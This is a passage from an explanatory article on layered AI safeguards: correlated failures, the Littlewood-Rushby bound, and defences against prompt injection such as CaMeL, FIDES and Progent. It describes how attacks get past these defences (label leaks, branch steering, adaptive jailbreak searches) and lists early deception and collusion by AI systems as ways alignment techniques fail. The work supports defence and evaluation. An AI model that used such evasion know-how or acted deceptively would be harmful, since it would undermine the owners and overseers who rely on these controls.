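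Someone using several models to answer a legal question can't tell which model in the minority is right. The owner of a safety filter can avoid this problem by blocking whenever any judge objects, but this causes more false alarms.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original missile-interceptor specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test of 200 cases. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

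Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if their failures had been independent. For the students' programs in 1986, the number was about ten times that expected. Different agents often made identical mistakes. Among pairs of programs from different agents that each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these programs used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

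Ron and colleagues conclude that majority voting is a useful engineering strategy despite these shared faults. Votes among three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting that one program. Voting could not correct the shared faults, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

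*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports modest gains from voting in a broader test, which used programs by 12 models for 224 programming problems. A program or a group counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share was only 24% when one model had written all five programs. Using different programming languages helped a little, and changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary ones.

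However, groups from a single model were more reliable overall, at 94% compared with 91% for mixed groups of five. This is probably because Nogueira and colleagues removed programs that failed basic tests, which left more programs from the better models, so those models supplied more of the single-model groups. As with Gorbett and colleagues' pairs, the more diverse group is not always better.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

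Training methods meant to make AI systems safe can also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven alignment techniques, ways of getting an AI system to behave as people intend.

- **Human feedback** rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles.
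- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and changes them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.
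- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

For each technique, Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might make it fail. "Too costly" means developers may not accept the expense or the loss of performance. "Early deception" means a model learns early in training to pretend to share human goals. "Emergent misalignment" is bad behaviour across many areas after training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The last column covers models that behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

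| Technique | Too costly | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | AI systems collude | Emergent misalignment | Checking is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
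| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the technique is vulnerable. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. All three train a model in similar ways after it has learnt most of its abilities, and all depend on somebody being able to judge its work. Because they fit the way companies already build models, they are cheap and easy to combine, but they also share many weaknesses.

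Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair, since dangerous generalisation is the only weakness the table shows for both. Nobody knows yet whether the two work well together, or whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI shares no definite weakness with human feedback, but it would require a new way of building AI systems, and developers may be unwilling to pay for it.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over ones that fail less often. Yang's crude list of 50 patterns gives this some support, because it caught actions that three better layers had missed. But it caught only 9 such actions, so a technique with unusual weaknesses still has to work reasonably often.

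Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory" because it relies on argument instead of tests and covers only a sample of techniques and weaknesses. Some entries in their table are guesses by analogy. For example, they mark AI feedback as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because it resembles human feedback, although it is not publicly known whether the models that showed the problem had been trained with AI feedback. Their table is also inconsistent with their text in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it in the table as vulnerable to neither. Adding those two would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four.

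The table also cannot show how often two techniques would fail together, because a "yes" means only that the chance of failure under that condition is not negligible. If two techniques each failed independently 30% of the time when a model was deceptive, both would fail in 9% of those cases. If the same deception defeated both, both would fail in 30% of them, but the table would still show "yes" for each.

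## Pairing a probabilistic layer with a guaranteed one

An owner who pairs two fallible layers can't simply multiply their failure probabilities and has to measure how often both miss the same cases. If one layer might have no flaws at all, the owner can instead multiply the chance that the other layer fails by the chance that this one has a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby proved this for systems such as reactor protection, and several teams have since built controls for AI agents that might qualify.

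### Two meanings of "deterministic"

A control is deterministic in the everyday sense if it always gives the same answer to the same input. The email agent's rule layer is deterministic in this sense, so a pattern that misses a command once will miss it every time. A trained classifier is also deterministic if nobody updates it and it makes no random choices.

Security researchers call a control guaranteed if it upholds a stated property on every input. For example, if an agent has only one way to send mail, a small program can check every recipient against the owner's contacts and block messages to any other address. The program doesn't have to understand the message, and it works even if an attacker completely controls the language model.

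Text-matching rules always give the same answer to the same input, but that does not guarantee they prevent harm. A pattern that forbids one spelling of the delete command blocks that spelling every time, but a short script can still delete the files the owner wants to protect. The rule layer that missed over half the harmful actions in areas it was not written for had blind spots, as a classifier does. For estimating risk, it is a probabilistic layer, even though its answers involve no chance.

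### Why the two probabilities multiply

Suppose either of two layers can prevent the harm alone. Layer A is complex and fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability pA. Layer B is so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it is used. Nobody can be sure that it is perfect, so pB is the probability that it is not. Littlewood and Rushby's proof has five steps.

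1. Harm gets through only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A succeeds or B is perfect, the system is safe. Therefore P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. An imperfect B might still stop most of what A misses. Assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The first factor is then 1, and P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
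3. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
4. Any flaw in B was there before the demand arrived. Knowing about it gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, so P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) = pA.
5. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ pA·pB.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the fourth step with two urns. The first contains every demand that could occur, and the second contains every program that the developers of B might have written. Drawing a bad program from the second urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

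The fourth step would fail for two ordinary layers, because the same cases tend to be hard for both and their joint miss rate therefore includes a covariance. It holds here because pB is the probability that B is imperfect, not its rate of failure per demand. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is, and the second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

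In an earlier example, two similar layers each missed 5.9% of cases and both missed 2.5%. If the owner replaces one of them with a layer that has a 10% chance of being flawed, at most 0.59% of cases get through, even if the flaw affects exactly the cases the remaining layer is most likely to miss.

That 0.59% is an average over two possibilities. In any particular system, either B is perfect and nothing gets through, or B is flawed and up to 5.9% gets through. If a thousand companies install the same B, either all of them are safe or all of them are exposed.

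### Doubts that spread from one layer to the other

The proof treats pA and pB as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and one belief can affect the other. If A keeps failing in tests, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the job, and so trust B less as well.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers understood it. If they did, pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01. If they did not, pA is 0.009 and pB is 0.19. The averages are 0.005 and 0.1, and their product is 0.0005. But the average of the two possible products is 0.00086, about 1.7 times as high.

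Littlewood and Rushby argue that such doubts can only come from something the layers share, such as a sensor or a misunderstanding of what the system is for. They put all of these doubts into one number, C, the probability of a common fault, and assume that such a fault always defeats both layers. If PA and PB are the assessor's own estimates, the probability of failure is at most about

C + PA·PB

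With C = 0.00001, PA = 0.001 and PB = 0.01, this gives

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Layer A alone would fail once in 1,000, so adding B cuts failures by a factor of 50, although the assessor thinks there is one chance in a hundred that B is flawed.

Half of the remaining risk comes from C. Making B ten times less likely to be flawed would reduce the total only to 0.000011, and no improvement to either layer could bring it below 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby thought real common faults might be as rare as one in ten million, but they chose a larger C in line with the limits British assessors place on such claims.

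An assessor who does not want to estimate C can use a rule that Littlewood and Rushby quote from later work, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This claim is very strong, but it carries a 15% doubt, the sum of the original 5% and 10%.

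### The two systems at Sizewell B

The theorem grew out of the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The plant's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software because it does much more than shut the reactor down, such as constantly testing its own hardware. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the system's target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

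The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby think engineers might have been able to claim that its design had no faults at all. A regulator would probably not accept this as certain, but might accept it as very likely, and the theorem turns that judgement into a number. (The calculation leaves out physical breakdowns, which engineers understand better and expect to contribute little.)

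The secondary system's advantage depends on staying simple, because adding the primary system's extra functions would also add places where a fault could occur. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that the secondary system is free of faults, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole layer must then be replaced. By that standard, a filter whose developers patch it after every successful attack is not a candidate for layer B.

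### When B is only nearly perfect

Testing alone cannot establish that B is perfect, because a program that fails once in a billion demands will pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a layer "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is no more than some tiny number ε (epsilon). If pB now stands for the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the system fails with probability at most

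ε(1 − pB) + pA·pB

The first term covers the case in which B is quasi-perfect. B then fails on at most ε of demands, so the two layers fail together on at most ε of demands. The second term is the same worst case as before, and setting ε to zero gives the original theorem.

The right ε depends on the use. If a reactor's protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 0.0001 gives it a 99% chance of never failing. But that ε is too large to help much in a pair. With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the bound is 0.00011, and almost all of that comes from ε. With an ε of one in ten million, the bound falls to 0.0000101, which is only 1% above what it would be if ε were zero.

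It takes a great many tests to show that a layer is quasi-perfect. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an ε of one in a million and figures loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 programs (22%) never failed. The table shows the highest chance that B is not quasi-perfect after it has passed every test, with at least 90% confidence.

| Tests passed without a failure | If at least 22% of such programs are perfect | If at least 90% are perfect |
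|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

Passing a hundred thousand tests adds little confidence in B if the developers' methods rarely produce a perfect program. Most of the confidence in B therefore has to come from its simplicity and proofs about its code.

### Fixed limits on AI agents

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Three systems published in 2025 limit what an agent can do even if its model follows those instructions. Researchers have tested all three on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data.

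Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the strictest design of this kind. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of it as a framework that treats language models as untrusted components.

1. One model, which receives only the owner's request, writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, pay it.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools of its own.
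3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before it uses a tool.

If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that read the instruction cannot add one.

This protection makes the agent less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that in an adapted run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The rival system completed 59, and so did Progent, which let at least 20 attacks through. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

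Microsoft's FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies that use these labels. A consequential action may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it, and data may be sent only to people who are allowed to read it.

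The labels spread, so once the main model has read a stranger's email, everything it proposes counts as untrusted and the agent can do very little. FIDES therefore stores the email where the main model cannot read it and has a quarantined model answer narrow questions about it, such as whether the sender is asking for a meeting. A policy can let the main model act on a yes-or-no answer, because such an answer cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

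The table below gives results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column is the average of the completion rates for the four kinds of task without an attack.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES | off | 21 | 61% |
| Basic | on | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | on | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent. The basic agent in that comparison runs with checks, and without them it completed far more tasks than FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16%.

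The zeros also depend on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful injections against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed each one and excluded all three, because the policy had blocked the action or allowed it on purpose, or because the attacker had only changed some text. The test therefore shows that FIDES stopped every attack that violated its policies.

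Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) requires the fewest changes to an existing agent. It compares each tool call with a list of rules, such as "Slack messages may go only to Alice", and blocks any call that no rule allows. Because a fixed list could not suit every task, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, and the rest, 6% of the total, need approval.

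On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent had little effect on how many tasks were completed on either benchmark. However, these experiments did little to test Progent's guarantee that permissions never grow without approval. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every request, so the 1.0% mainly measures how well a language model writes rules. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion of permissions, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

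### Combining fixed limits with model-based checks

Fixed limits and models that resist manipulation can work on the same path. Shi and colleagues tried Progent with two models that already resisted most injections.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed alone | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The combination was better than either defence alone, but the two may not be independent. Progent let through about one in 40 of the attacks that fooled GPT-4o. At that rate, about 0.2% of attacks would have succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and about 0.1% against Meta-SecAlign. The attacks that fool a resistant model may be those that look most like part of the user's task, which would make them harder for Progent's rules to block. This evidence is weak, though, because 0.5% of AgentDojo's 629 attacks is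 only about three.

Researchers from the CaMeL and FIDES teams have also worked together on mixed designs, with colleagues from several other organisations. Their 2025 paper on design patterns for securing agents, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, recommends trading some usefulness for security. The patterns keep a language model in the agent but prevent it from solving arbitrary tasks.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) combines a probabilistic control with a guaranteed one in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model never receives the screen, so it writes a plan in advance with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. This guarantees that the agent takes only actions in the plan. Agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

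The agent still needs a model to determine from the screen which branch applies. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent will click on it as its plan directs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They tested two checks against it, one that compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one that consults an independent model. Both checks have weaknesses, and the researchers conclude that any defence against this kind of attack on screen-using agents "will necessarily be probabilistic". A policy can't sensibly forbid clicks the way it can forbid payments to strangers, because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer.

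### What a guarantee leaves out

The code that enforces a guarantee can have errors. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that plant false values in an agent's data. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL's two-model design without policy checks. With the normal checks on, the rate fell only to 23.1%, because the code lost the "untrusted" label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value. A stricter mode stopped every attack.

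The flawed B stopped fewer than one in ten of the attacks that got past the rest of the system, though in principle it could have stopped most of them. This makes the theorem's worst-case assumption look realistic.

Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, and changes it to false only if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program doesn't make the change, so the tracker doesn't mark the variable as secret. The agent can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. Another leak comes from a loop that retries blocked programs. Each attempt reveals one bit through whether the policy blocked it, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

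Their answer is an agent framework with machine-checked proofs about how information can flow through it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built with it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proofs don't cover whether an attacker can achieve anything through the flows that are allowed.

A control can also work as specified and still do the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in May 1997 on which a monitor checked for faulty data from the plane's electronics and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible. The plane was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover.

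The rules for an agent are at least as hard to get right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that people often make mistakes when writing them by hand. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies FIDES-style labels to the commands an agent runs, warns that complex rule sets are hard to configure. Even the simple rule about the owner's contacts doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a contact's account.

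An attacker can cause harm using only permitted actions. A hostile email can make FIDES's quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the owner's manager. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop a seller from tricking an agent into preferring the seller's product over other valid choices, or block an attack that only changes what the agent tells its user.

If B cannot act on a harm, it is not on that harm's path, and the product pA·pB does not apply. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful actions, B has a 1% chance of being flawed, and B's property covers 80% of harmful actions. At most 0.1% of the covered actions get through, compared with 10% of the uncovered ones. In total, at most 2.08% of harmful actions get through, and at least 96% of those come from the uncovered 20%.

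The combined miss rate also depends on which actions the judge finds difficult. If the judge misses 30% of the uncovered actions and 5% of the covered ones, its own miss rate is still 10%, but the combined rate rises to 6.04%. This pattern is quite likely, because harm that nobody can describe in a simple rule also tends to be hard for a model to judge.

### Which kind of layer to rely on

Many security specialists think that classifiers should only supplement other controls. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler argues that guardrails (filters and models that watch other models) are "not first-order security controls", because attackers can get past every one of them. He imagines an alternate history in which web developers relied on firewalls as their first and often only defence, and flaws persisted. He thinks developers have treated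 AI the same way. In his view, a model that has read untrusted data should have no access to anything sensitive.

Much harm depends on meaning, which fixed rules can't check. A list of permitted recipients, for example, can't stop the email agent from sending a real customer a misleading promise. Shi and colleagues found that most of the attacks on ASB that got past Progent's model-written rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They doubt that even a person could have told the tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

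Brauchler is right about harm that a simple property can describe. An owner who can limit recipients to known contacts should do so before buying a better judge, because the limit holds however clever the injection is. But the judge is the only control on a path that no fixed rule covers, so "supplement" is the wrong word for it there.

Brauchler also suggests imagining that an attacker has replaced every model in the system, and working out what damage could follow. For the email agent, this means crossing the judge out of the table of controls, which would leave the uploads and the deleted folders with no control. Closing the file-sharing connection and keeping copies that the agent cannot delete, both described earlier, would still work. Neither would prevent the misleading promise, so a better judge is worthwhile there.

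Fixed limits also reduce an agent's usefulness more than their supporters sometimes suggest. With FIDES's checks, an agent completed 50% of its tasks, compared with 84% for a basic agent. An owner might accept that drop for bank transfers but not for sorting newsletters.

### Guarantees stated as probabilities

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that language models and their environments are too unpredictable for a yes-or-no guarantee to be the right goal for a whole agent, though they would prefer one where it is achievable. They propose layers that each have a contract, which guarantees a stated property with at least a certain probability if a stated assumption holds.

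One example is a care-home robot that visits residents and brings them water. One layer checks that the robot's plan follows its instructions and the home's rules. A second checks that the robot is operating in conditions it is certified for, and would keep it out of a room during a medical procedure. A third controls its movements so that it does not hit anyone. Each layer after the first assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds.

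These layers are mostly parallel, in the sense used here, because each prevents a different failure and all three have to work. The probability that the robot is safe is therefore

P(plan is sound) × P(conditions are suitable, given a sound plan) × P(movements are safe, given both)

If each factor is 95%, the robot is safe 85.7% of the time, less often than any single layer holds. Bensalem and colleagues say that strengthening one layer cannot make up for a gap in another.

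Correlated failures make the robot safer here, whereas they make overlapping layers less reliable. If each of the three layers fails 5% of the time and they always fail together, the robot is safe 95% of the time. If they never fail together, it is safe only 85% of the time. One of the paper's formulas is wrong because it adds the chances that each pair of layers fails together to the 85% and presents the result as a minimum. When all three always fail together, this gives a minimum of 100%, although the true figure is 95%.

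Nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities well for a language-model agent. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the steps in a log are not independent trials. The estimates also have to be redone whenever the developer changes the model. Bensalem and colleagues list both obstacles, along with conditions that drift from those in which the developers tested the robot.

A classifier does not qualify as layer B even when its miss probability is well supported. Suppose a developer could guarantee that a judge misses at most 1% of harmful actions. It could still miss the same hard cases as another judge, so the owner could not multiply the two miss rates. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, that judge would be quasi-perfect only with an ε of 0.01, and the bound for the pair would be about 1%, no better than for the judge alone.

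## Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

A judge that misses 1% of harmful actions may be good enough against an agent's honest mistakes but almost useless against someone who can keep trying. If the agent makes 20 harmful mistakes a month, the judge lets one through every five months on average. An attacker who wants the invoices needs only one email to work and can send 100 in an afternoon.

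If each attempt gets through with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Attempts | One layer that misses 1% | Two independent layers that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The second layer makes the attacker's job 100 times longer. That may defeat a person who types each email, but probably not a program that writes them. The benefit also depends heavily on the layers' misses being independent. If the misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds rises from 1% to 10%.

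### Random misses and fixed blind spots

The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. A rule layer gives the same result every time it sees the same attempt. If it misses 1% of possible attempts, it always misses those and always blocks the rest. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a blocked attempt, but may find one that gets through by varying it, and can then reuse that one.

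| What the attacker does | Chance of success if misses are random | Chance of success if blind spots are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one attempt 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Sends 100 different attempts, chosen at random | 63% | 63% |
| Reuses an attempt that has already worked | 1% each time | 100% each time |

A fixed blind spot is better for the owner until an attacker finds it, and much worse afterwards. The attacker can also exploit it at every other company that runs the same rule layer.

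AI layers fall between the two columns. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts to a language model a second time, with a setting that should have removed all randomness, and 6.3% of the responses still differed. They also asked an LLM grader the same question twice in 6,474 cases, and the verdict changed in 4.7% of them. An attacker who resends a blocked email to an agent with an LLM judge therefore gains a little, but will usually gain more by changing the email.

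If two layers each miss a fixed 1% of possible attempts and their blind spots are unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt may need far fewer than 10,000 tries. If whatever gets past the first layer keeps working while the attacker varies the rest, it takes about 100 attempts to get past the first layer and about 100 more to get past the second. The owner can make this harder by giving the same reply whichever layer blocks an action.

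### What repeated attempts achieve in tests

Real success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, because some targets are much harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a 2025 test in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

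Anthropic published more detailed results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Shade, an attack program from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. It had already trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran the test with and without an extra layer of probes, which check what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The last column shows how many scenarios Shade would have breached if every attempt had had the same chance of success.

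| Attacker | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | off | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 39.8 |
| Original Shade | on | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 21.7 |
| Stronger Shade | off | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Stronger Shade | on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped four-fifths of the attempts that would have succeeded, but the attacker still won in every scenario. For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios lost fell only from 38 to 36. The rate per attempt is the relevant measure if attackers get one try, but if they get 200, it is the number of scenarios lost.

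An average can also hide a single weak point. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, 5 of 2,800 attacks succeeded (0.18%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, the chance of all five falling in the same scenario would have been about 1 in 38,000. In that scenario, an attacker could expect to succeed about once in 40 attempts.

Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and each attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

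Defences look much stronger in tests with a fixed set of attacks. In one browser test, Anthropic replayed attacks that had worked on an older model, ten times in each of 110 scenarios. None succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it ran with auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that checks the agent's actions. But nobody had adapted those attacks to auto mode, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust against fixed attacks.

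### The attacker as a common cause

An attacker looks for weaknesses that two components share, unlike a flood that happens to disable two pumps. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, asked how much of the theory of diverse software still applies when an attacker causes the failures.

Littlewood and Strigini first had to defend using probability at all, because some security specialists objected that attacks are deliberate and therefore not random. They replied that the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. The owner can't know when the next new kind of intrusion will succeed, so it makes sense to ask how long that is likely to take. They limited this to new intrusions because attackers who have found a hole may use it intensively until somebody closes it, as the last row of the table on blind spots would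 suggest.

Another common objection is that anyone who can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was true of some threats but not others. Their example was the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. In principle the service survives as long as one server works.

| Threat | What having 13 servers achieves |
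|---|---|
| Fires and hardware faults at separate sites | All 13 are extremely unlikely to fail together |
| Physical attacks on the buildings | The attacker needs nearly 13 times the effort |
| Guessing a different strong password for each server | The attacker needs 13 times the effort |
| A hidden way in that all the servers share | The attacker needs hardly any extra effort |
| Corrupting one server so that the damage spreads to the rest | The attacker can choose any of the 13 |

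In the last row, the extra servers make matters worse because they act like parallel controls. Running different software on the servers would help with the way in that they share, but it could make the problem in the last row worse, as with packet filters on separate entrances.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make layers fail on different cases. Two are familiar from software. *Separation* means isolating the layers from shared causes of failure, and *forced diversity* means building them by different methods. The third, *tailored diversity*, means choosing each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Software developers can rarely do this, because they don't know which faults to expect. Security specialists have a better chance, because they can sort attacks into types and test each layer on each type.

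Suppose an owner can afford two of three intrusion detectors, and 90% of past attacks were type 1 and 10% were type 2.

| Detector | Type 1 missed | Type 2 missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 54.5% |

A works better with C than with B, even though C alone misses more than half of all attacks. If misses are independent within each type, A and B together miss 3.8% of attacks, while A and C miss 3.0%. The gap grows once the attackers notice that type 2 works better and use nothing else. A and B then miss 36% of attacks, while A and C still miss 3.0%.

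Littlewood and Strigini wanted testers to report results for each type of attack instead of one average, because attackers control the mix of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison with reliability engineering no longer holds here, since its models assume a fixed, if unknown, mix of demands. The example suggests that the mathematics can still help, because the formulas hold for any mix the attacker picks. But the owner can't rely on a miss rate or a correlation measured on last year's mix. It is safer to compare pairs of layers on the type of attack that each pair handles worst, although that doesn't help with types nobody has tested.

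### Seven safeguards under attack

Yang's comparison of rule layers and judges used fixed actions with no attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead put seven safeguards around a language model, any one of which could stop an attack, and attacked them with a search program that adapted to whichever defence it faced. The safeguards were two filters for unusual text, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, an instruction reminding the model to refuse, and a wrapper that tries several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority result.

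They chose Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023, because it is easy to break, and repeated the work with Llama-2-7B from the same year. In three separate runs, the program tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. It typically tried about 720 prompts per request, so the success rates below are the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets a harmful answer, not the miss rates for single prompts.

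The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse.

- **Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each layer?** The attacker may write a different prompt for each layer.
- **Do two layers miss the same prompt?** This is the question that the formula for joint misses answers.
- **How often does an attacker beat the assembled stack?** This is what the owner needs to know.

On the first question, the 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the attack against the model with no safeguards had a similar correlation, 0.62 on average, so the pairs' correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses on their own. Most of the similarity seems to come from the requests, some of which the model readily complies with whatever safeguards are around it.

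The guard model blocked 786 of 800 prompts from all the searches, while four of the seven safeguards each blocked 30 or fewer and otherwise passed on the model's own answer. Two of those four never blocked anything, so their correlation with each other was 1.

For the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the assembled stacks with the prediction that an attack was likely to beat a stack if it had beaten every member separately.

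| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
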